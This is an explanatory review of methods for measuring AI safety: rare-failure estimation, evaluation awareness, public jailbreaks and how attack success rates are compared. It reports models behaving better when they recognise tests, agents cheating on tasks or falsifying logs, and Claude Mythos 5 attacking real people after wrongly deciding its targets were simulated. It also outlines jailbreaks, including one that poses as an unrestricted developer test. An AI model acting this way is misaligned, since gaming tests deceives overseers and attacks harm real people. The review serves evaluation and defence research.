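A larger sample would measure rare failures more precisely, but it would have to be very large. An estimate based on $K$ failures has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{K}$ of its value, so measuring the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations to within 10% would take about 100 failures, and therefore about a billion replayed conversations.

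Williams and colleagues also suggest that future versions sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a program marks 1% of conversations as risky, and the developer draws half of a sample of 100,000 conversations from that 1%. Suppose also that the new model fails in 1% of the risky conversations and 0.02% of the others.

| | Risky | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 1% | 99% |
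| Conversations sampled | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures found | 500 | 10 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |

The raw failure rate is 510 in 100,000, or 0.51%. To correct it, the developer multiplies each failure by its group's share of real use divided by its share of the sample:

$$\frac{500 \times 0.02 + 10 \times 1.98}{100{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

The raw figure was therefore about 17 times too high.

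Oversampling can make the estimate less precise. In this example, two-thirds of the corrected rate comes from just ten failures in ordinary conversations, so the standard error is about 21% of the estimate, compared with 18% for a plain random sample of the same size. The developer still learns far more about risky conversations, because the plain sample would contain only about ten failures from them. If ordinary conversations failed only once in a million, the standard error would be 6% with oversampling and 31% without it. Oversampling works best when the developer already has a good idea of where the failures are.

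The correction also requires knowing how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. If risky conversations are really 2% of use, the corrected rate should be 0.04%. Reweighting the Challenging Prompts can't produce a rate, because they come from conversations that had already gone wrong, and conversations that earlier models handled well had no chance of selection. Red-team prompts have the same problem, because no one knows what share of real users would send them.

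Reweighting also can't help with a failure that no past conversation would trigger, such as one that depends on an ability the old model lacked.

### Extrapolating from small probabilities

A prompt that gets a safe reply today may get a dangerous one if someone sends it 10,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They measure the chance that each test prompt produces a particular bad output, then look at how the highest chance grows as the number of prompts increases. If $p_n$ is the chance for the riskiest prompt in a set of $n$, their method assumes that

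$$-\log(-\log p_n) = c + d\log n$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest of 10,000 should work about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

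When Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but far too rough to give a failure rate. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. In the misuse experiments, this source was a Claude model asked to write requests about 19 dangerous substances. Real attackers would change their requests after seeing what failed, a problem the researchers leave to later work.

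Small failure probabilities are hard to measure because a single reply per request can miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 313 plain requests in the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when asked 10,000 times.

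To avoid generating so many replies, the team altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from this altered version and corrected the result:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model, respectively, would write reply $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The correction is the same as for risky conversations, but applied to replies instead of prompts. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

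The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

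Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. They point out that replaying conversations gives imprecise estimates for rare failures, while automated red teaming finds extreme failures without showing how probable they are. Their program works towards rare behaviour in stages. It might find the 10% of prompts that produce the longest replies, explore variations of those, and keep the most extreme 10% again. After four stages, it has reached behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000.

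The weakness is that the prompts don't resemble what people write. The program assembles them from word fragments chosen by a mathematical rule, so that every prompt has a known probability. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their results don't estimate how often a failure occurs in use. The results can be used to compare models under the same artificial conditions. So far the team has tested only for excessively long and repetitive replies.

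Developers also want typical examples of a rare failure, because the most extreme ones may be misleading. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods can produce them. They generated a billion short replies from a small model, which gave them a true sample of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000, and compared each method's examples with that sample. Methods that use little compute, including special instructions and changes to the model's internal activity, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and produced unrepresentative examples. Training the model on real examples of the failure did better than these methods after about a million runs. But someone first has to find those examples by ordinary sampling, which takes the compute that these methods are supposed to save.

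## Prompts that a model recognises or has been trained on

A prompt's text often contains clues to its origin, and the same text may have appeared in the model's training data. Either can change the response. A model might behave well only because a prompt looks like a test, or refuse a famous jailbreak only because its developer trained it to refuse that one.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

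Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. Researchers use the term for at least three things. A model may be able to identify a test when asked, it may mention unprompted while working that the task could be a test, or it may behave differently because it recognises one.

Williams and colleagues measured the first two on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Another program searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A third looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

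| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Alignment test mentioned in reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public, coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
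| OpenAI-Proof QA (private, questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private, coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms in real use came from people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with school assignments. A replayed conversation has few of these cues because it keeps a real user's words.

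The first column probably overstates how much the model notices while it works, because the copy saw the whole conversation and was asked a direct question. The copy identified nearly every AIME problem as a test, but the model solving those problems rarely reasoned about grading. Recognising a competition problem is also harmless if the model solves it the same way for a student.

These figures compare replayed conversations with whole test suites, most of which aren't attempts to get past safeguards. They don't compare jailbreaks written by experts with jailbreaks written by programs, so they can't show which kind a model recognises more easily.

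Newer models more often mention that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

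A model can learn to recognise tests without being trained directly to do so. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model that was meant only to improve its capabilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since metagaming also increased on tasks where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

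### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model fails at a rate $f_T$ when it treats a situation as a test and $f_R$ when it treats it as real. If it treats a share $a$ of cases as tests, its overall failure rate is

$$F = a f_T + (1-a) f_R$$

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts it treats as tests ($f_T$) and 10% of those it treats as real use ($f_R$). If it treats 99% of the prompts in a test suite as tests, the suite will show a failure rate of about 1.1%. If it treats only 5% of prompts in real use as tests, its failure rate there will be about 9.6%. But if $f_T$ and $f_R$ are equal, the two failure rates will match even if the model recognises every prompt in the suite. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance.

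Most published figures are about $a$, but the possible error in a test depends just as much on the gap between $f_T$ and $f_R$. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity were connected to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This is closer than the 96% figure to a measure of acting on awareness, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The audits were too optimistic if awareness made the model more careful, and too pessimistic if it made the model more careless.

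Experiments that change only a model's beliefs about its situation come closer to measuring how much recognising a test affects its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes removing the passages in which a model reasoned that it was in a test. Covert misbehaviour then increased, which means this reasoning had been making the model look better.

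*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which telling a recent model that it was being tested greatly reduced its cheating. The task included a planted opportunity to cheat, and the experiment added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task whose grading had exploitable flaws. The experiment used a single task, and the author calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may sometimes have suspected a test even without the extra line, in which case the true effect of suspecting a test is larger.

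By contrast, in OpenAI's latest results, all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), examined how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. The gap was largest for models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. For instance, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real work.

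The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentions what the benchmark measures, so it revealed part of the objective as well as the fact that the model was being tested. The models and tasks were also different. But Hsu and Arnesen's results still show that evaluators can't assume a model that recognises a test will look safer than it is.

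In July 2026, a mistaken belief about testing led Claude Mythos 5 to attempt a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity evaluation it was undergoing at the UK AI Security Institute. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

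Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model concludes in its reasoning that the scenario isn't real. I don't think this makes every simulated failure equivalent to a real one, since the rates of failure may differ. But a model's belief that it is being tested is a weak reason to dismiss its bad behaviour, because that belief can be wrong.

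A model's awareness of being tested is harder to study when the model doesn't mention it. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gives the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal activity because they can't separate these two explanations from the responses alone.

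### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to remove the cues. Replaying real conversations does this well where suitable ones exist, and OpenAI's simulated tools extend the approach to agents. Williams and colleagues built the tool simulator over eight rounds, alternately making the simulations more convincing and making the program that detected them stricter. Anthropic has also filtered implausible moves out of the scenarios that its Petri tool generates.

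Making prompts more realistic is only a partial solution, because many of the most important tests involve situations that seldom happen. An AI agent that finds evidence of a crime, an unguarded password and a chance to act unobserved all together has some reason to suspect a test, even if the emails are well written. Evaluators can instead alter the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes, as testers did with Claude Mythos Preview. Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that evaluators could also record the model's guess about the test's purpose and look separately at the runs where it guessed wrong.

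Recognition is a smaller problem for ordinary jailbreaks than for these scenarios. If a model refuses a request for a weapon because the wording looks like a test, it will probably also refuse a criminal who sends the same wording under the same conditions. The result is misleading only about how the model responds to criminals who word the request differently. Attackers can also try to exploit what a model has learned about testing, as a jailbreak for a Chinese model shows.

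### A public jailbreak that still worked

Developers may deliberately train a model on a published jailbreak or block it, and the jailbreak may also end up in a later model's training data by accident. Failures found in private logs can also affect how later models are trained. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then work to improve their models' scores on those tests. So even an unpublished prompt can lose much of its value as a test of that developer's models.

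Prompts also become outdated as people start using models for other things. Sheahan and Carroll warn of this problem with old public conversations. Rewording an old prompt doesn't fix this problem.

Testers should be able to detect the effect of exposure by sending known and new versions of an attack to the same model. The 2023 results for GPT-3.5 are consistent with such an effect, since changing a tenth of the words in well-known jailbreaks nearly doubled their success rate on the updated model. Comparable tests of current models seem to be rare.

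A partial exception is *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers sent harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's own API, the interface that lets other programs use its model. They sent the requests plainly and with three attacks:

| Form of the request | Success rate | Attacker's time |
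|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | None |
| Public jailbreak for the older V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| First attack by FAR.AI | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Second attack by FAR.AI | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media and needed no changes. It presents the conversation as a developer's test without restrictions, so it works by misleading the model about its situation. V4-Pro is one of the models that can detect when they are being evaluated, according to research that Constantin (2026) describes in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. That ability didn't protect it from this jailbreak.

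The comparison can't measure how much exposure usually helps, because all three attacks succeeded almost every time. It does show that if DeepSeek tried to fix this jailbreak, the fix failed. The other two attacks also needed more access than the public one, which required only the user's message.

Struppek and colleagues emphasise that nobody can recall the published weights of an open model, so the jailbreak may work indefinitely on downloaded copies. An attack on a hosted model can stop working once the provider blocks it, and DeepSeek could still block this text on its own servers.

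If a developer had tested V4-Pro only with plain requests, it would have found no failures. If it had used a new attack, it would have learned that the safeguards were weak, but not that a stranger's old post was enough to defeat them.

### Why refusing a famous attack shows so little

A well-known attack gives lopsided evidence. Suppose that a robust system refuses such an attack 99% of the time, and a fragile one refuses it 20% of the time if it has never met it and 95% of the time if its developer trained it on that attack. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the developer did so. A fragile system then refuses with probability

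$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.80$$

| Result | Known attack | Equally strong new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal favours "robust" by | 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 | 0.99 / 0.20 ≈ 5 |
| Failure favours "fragile" by | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 | 0.80 / 0.01 = 80 |

In an example with invented numbers, someone who starts out thinking a system is as likely to be robust as fragile should be only 55% confident that it is robust after it refuses a known attack, but 95% confident that it is fragile after the attack succeeds. This difference depends mainly on how likely the developer is to have already dealt with the attack.

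In this example, the new attack is better evidence about robustness, whether or not the system resists it. A failure on the known attack also shows that anyone who can copy a post can break the system, and it makes it much more likely that the developer skipped an easy precaution. If the system is fragile, the failure raises the chance that its developer never trained it on the attack from 20% to 80%.

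The same reasoning applies to R1, a DeepSeek model that preceded V4-Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked. This showed that R1 lacked effective protection against those prompts. If it had refused them all, the result could have meant either that its safeguards were good or only that its developer had read the same lists.

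To show that a system resists attack, a developer needs a record of people or programs trying to find new attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the team ran, and the team found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000. The estimated costs for the four models tested varied more than a hundredfold. The UK AI Security Institute has similarly measured the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government, the institute's testers needed minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, although they could still break every system they tested.

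These measures are better than a refusal rate on old prompts because the search can adapt to what the developer has already fixed, but they also go out of date once somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

### Private test sets

Keeping prompts secret helps keep them out of a model's training data, but the model can still recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's two private suites as tests about as reliably as the public ones, because test prompts look like tests whether or not the model has seen them before.

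Test prompts are also hard to keep secret. When an outside tester sends private prompts to a hosted model, the developer can keep them unless an agreement prevents it. A developer's own private test suite can become less reliable if staff repeatedly adjust models to improve the score, even if no model ever trains on the prompts.

The larger drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't check whether the prompts were hard, whether several hundred of them were versions of one idea, or whether the grading was sensible. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a non-public test called PortBench, which measures how well models translate command-line programs between programming languages. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description later. Keeping PortBench private causes fewer disputes than it would for a test of safeguards, because PortBench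 measures ability and people broadly agree on what a working program is.

A tester can get some of the benefits of both by publishing a random half of a set. Suppose there are 400 prompts, and a model released a year later fails on 5% of the 200 public ones and 15% of the 200 private ones. The two halves were equally hard on average, so the difference should be near zero if publication made no difference. Its standard error is

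$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.03$$

so a gap of 10 percentage points is more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The private half gives the better estimate of how the model handles unfamiliar prompts of this kind, and outsiders can read the public half to see what the kind is.

The calculation assumes that each prompt is a different attack. If some prompts are paraphrases of each other, the tester should keep each group of paraphrases in the same half. Otherwise a model trained on the published version of an attack may also refuse the private paraphrases, and the gap between the halves will disappear even though the model is no better at resisting new attacks.

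## When attack success rates from different sources can be compared

The two halves of a randomly split test set are easy to compare because they differ only in whether the prompts are public. In most published comparisons of attack success rates, several things differ at once. If an attack program has a success rate of 80% and a contest has 3%, the gap may come from how the two teams counted successes rather than from programs being better at attacking.

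Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions of this sort don't follow from the numbers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People compare success rates to support a claim that goes beyond the test itself, such as that one system is safer than another.
2. Each rate is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability. The criterion of success, the distribution of requests and the conditions of the attack determine what that probability is.
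3. If the two probabilities aren't worth comparing, neither are the rates.
4. If they are worth comparing, each rate still has to be a valid measurement of its own probability.
5. Published comparisons often fail one of these two requirements.

They compare the third step to a drug trial. Suppose that 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise without making the comparison any more meaningful.

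As Chouldechova and colleagues accept, none of this counts against existence findings, which need no rate.

### One reply against 392

The term "attack success rate" is used for at least two different probabilities: the chance that a single reply is a failure, and the chance that at least one of several replies is a failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, whose attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient search that adds a string of characters to the request. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

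Generation Exploitation used 49 settings and took eight replies with each, making 392 replies per request. A scoring program picked the most harmful-looking reply for the judge, so an attack succeeded more or less whenever any of the 392 was harmful. GCG revised its string 500 times and then got one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try could therefore score 98% by the first method and 1% by the second. A fairer test would get one reply for each of 392 of GCG's 500 strings and count the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

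A mismatch like this undermines a comparison only when it favours the conclusion. If GCG had scored higher with its single reply, readers could reasonably have called it the stronger attack on that model, because the other attack's extra tries could only have raised its own rate.

Knowing the number of tries isn't enough to convert between a one-try success rate and a many-try success rate. Suppose one model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the rest, while another has a 20% chance of answering each request on each try. With one try per request, both score about 20%. With 49 tries per request, if a single answer counts as a success, the first still scores 20% and the second almost 100%.

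Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 13B Chat when they varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. With one reply per request, the attack success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. With 49 replies per request, it rose steadily with temperature. The average chance of success barely changed, but more requests had a small chance instead of none. A reader therefore needs the results for each request to compare two studies that used different numbers of replies per request.

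How successes are counted often depends on where the prompts came from. Programs that generate prompts can easily retry, so their makers tend to report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. In contests, thousands of people send messages, so organisers may report successes per message or per session. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the success rate was 3.4% per message but 12.7% per session.

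Even one set of results can give several attack success rates. Suppose testers try each of three jailbreaks once on each of ten requests. The first works on requests 1 to 4, the second on 4 and 5, and the third on 6 to 8.

| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 9 of 30, or 30% |
| Success rate of the best single jailbreak | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Share of requests that any jailbreak breaks | 8 of 10, or 80% |

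Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used "Top-1" for both the second and the third rule. The second rule tends to overestimate the success rate on new requests, because the testers pick the best jailbreak after seeing how all three did on these ten requests.

### Sending plain requests fifty times

Many studies report a baseline, which is how often requests succeed without a jailbreak. This baseline is a useful check only if the plain requests get as many tries as the jailbreaks.

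Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving each about 50 tries per request but sending the plain requests only once. The plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of them got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

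The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% doesn't reliably measure what the best attack added. Llama 2 is also an old model, so the result provides little evidence about current safeguards. But it does show that researchers could credit a sophisticated attack with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

A recent result shows the opposite case. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% under one fixed attack. If each plain try has a 0.3% chance on average, 50 independent tries would succeed on at most

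$$1 - 0.997^{50} \approx 14\%$$

of requests, and on fewer if the successes are concentrated in a few of them. Retrying at the same settings can't come close to explaining this attack's success. The figures also show how much the conditions of attack matter: someone who compared the 0.3% with another model's rate under attack would get the safety of the two models badly wrong.

### Requests that aren't really harmful

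A study measures very little about safety if its supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. In some categories, such as adult content, plain requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. But one request in that category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any sensible rule.

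Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. For example, one request for talking points didn't specify a public policy, so Llama 3 picked national health insurance and wrote about that.

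Llama 3 refused the only clear violation, a request about targeting undecided voters. A model that refused this request and answered the other nine would have a 90% attack success rate on political activities, even though it behaved correctly in the one clear case. Chu and colleagues reported rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy.

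The same problem affects the resampling result, which used the same 160 requests. Some of the 83% must be acceptable answers to acceptable questions, so the figure isn't a rate of dangerous failures. The problem matters less when comparing resampling with jailbreaks, because both used the same requests.

Sometimes even an expert can't tell from a request whether an answer would be harmful. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a Scale AI test made up of chemistry questions whose answers could support either legitimate research or an attack. US government specialists helped decide its scope and question types. Counting every answer as a failure would favour a model that refuses to help chemists, so a comparison on such questions needs a clear rule for when helping is wrong.

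Attack success rates for different harms are hard to compare because the requests may differ in difficulty. A test set might contain easy requests about adult content and very difficult ones about hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would make sense if both groups of requests were samples of what users actually ask. It would then show which failure is more common in use, but not which safeguard is inherently weaker.

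### Judges that make different mistakes

Suppose that everyone agrees on the requests and the number of tries. The judge can still make one system look worse than another. With one reply per request, the expected rate is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

where

- $E(\text{ASR})$ is the attack success rate that the judge would report on average;
- $\alpha$ is the true probability that an attack succeeds;
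- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates:

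| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes the judge catches (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Failed attacks it flags by mistake (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of replies it judges correctly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and counts more failed attacks as successes on system B. Its overall accuracy alone wouldn't show this difference, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

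A judge can make more mistakes on one model than on another. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Which of two other Claude models appeared safer also depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave their attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

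Judges can also err more on some styles of attack, so the source of a prompt affects its measured success even when every team uses the same judge. Strings from a gradient search sometimes make the model produce made-up or irrelevant text, which a judge may count as compliance. Checking for set phrases can also miss real successes. This method gave the translation attack tested by Nguyen and colleagues a rate of 96%, but it gave a persuasion attack a rate of zero on every model. A different judge put the persuasion attack's rate as high as 43% on GPT models.

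A standard correction is to rearrange the formula:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose that a program's attacks score 40% and an expert's score 34% on the same requests. Specialists then grade a sample of replies by hand. They find that the judge catches 90% of real successes from both sources, but wrongly flags 15% of the program's failures and only 5% of the expert's. The corrected rates are

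$$\frac{0.40 - 0.15}{0.90 - 0.15} \approx 33\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.34 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 34\%$$

so the program's lead disappears.

This correction works for one reply per request. When any of many replies can count as a success, each additional reply is another chance for a false alarm. False alarms may also have affected the resampling experiment, since very random settings can produce strange text.

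Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack, but few jailbreak studies do so. Testers also have to save the individual replies, because summary figures are often not enough to repair a comparison afterwards. Chouldechova's team had to rerun the experiments for its own case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

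An automated attempt usually costs much less than a human one, so matching the number of attempts doesn't show which source is better in practice, either. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore compares safeguards by the attacker's estimated cost.

### Two public rankings

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a ranking called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published another, the Safety Index. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, describes the index. The tracker includes 17 separate benchmarks. The table compares the tracker's tests of chemical and biological misuse with the index.

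| | Gray Swan's misuse tests | Artificial Analysis' index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the requests come from | Written by Gray Swan's researchers and kept private | Four public evaluations and one built in-house |
| Where the attacks come from | Gray Swan's public contests | Common techniques, in the in-house evaluation |
| What the score means | Chance of a break within one attempt | Weighted mean of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
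| Better score | Lower | Higher |
| Models | 54 | 56 |

The safest use of either ranking is to compare models on the same test. In Gray Swan's biological test, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in the same week of November. The test allows the same number of attempts against each model, so counting rules don't explain the gap. The test's requests are also private, so it is less likely that either developer trained on them.

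Comparing an old model with a new one is harder. If the tracker reuses attacks because they beat the old model, the new one will look safer even if it isn't.

Small gaps should also be read with caution. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3.3% on the biological test, close to Astra's 2.9%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, illustrates the uncertainty in another of the tracker's tests, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The top of that interval is just under the 8.0% rate of Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked several places lower.

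At such low rates, a judge's false alarms can make up much of the score. Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, but this doesn't establish that its biological safeguards are weaker, because the judge's errors alone could produce the gap. Suppose attacks of both kinds truly succeed 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of successes. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies about chemistry and 2% of those about biology, the expected scores are 1.4% and 2.9%. These error rates are invented, but ruling them out would require grading roughly a thousand safe replies in each field by hand. The biological requests may also be easier to get answered.

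The tracker's tests don't all report scores in the same unit. Faisal writes that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts" at indirect prompt injection. Since 94.3% of 15 is about 14.1, which isn't a whole number, the figure is probably the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts worked. The average chance per attempt could then be as low as 17%, so comparing 94.3% with the 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon would not show that injections are 15 times as likely to succeed against Nemotron.

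Comparing results from different testers is even riskier. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got biological-weapon information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. If one turn were equivalent to one of Gray Swan's attempts, Neon's 6.2% would rise to at most 27% over five independent turns, so the number of tries would explain only part of the difference. But a single Gray Swan attempt can include several turns. Also, 88% is Cisco's highest rate, and Cisco tested in July, before the November models were released. The two figures therefore can't show whether safeguards improved between July and November. Cisco's result does show that the safeguards it tested could fail within five turns, whatever the exact rate.

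For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would do the same. This makes the index a fair guide to what such an attacker could get from each model, at least with the techniques it tests. It can't show whether a closed model itself is better at refusing than an open one, because a filter around the closed model may have blocked some requests. It may also underrate the safety of an open model that a company runs behind a good filter.

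The first version includes only requests that have no legitimate use and involve harms nearly everyone condemns, which should reduce the problem with harmless questions. It leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation, so a high score is not evidence about those. Four of its five evaluations are public, so developers may already have trained on similar prompts, which may partly explain a newer model's better score.

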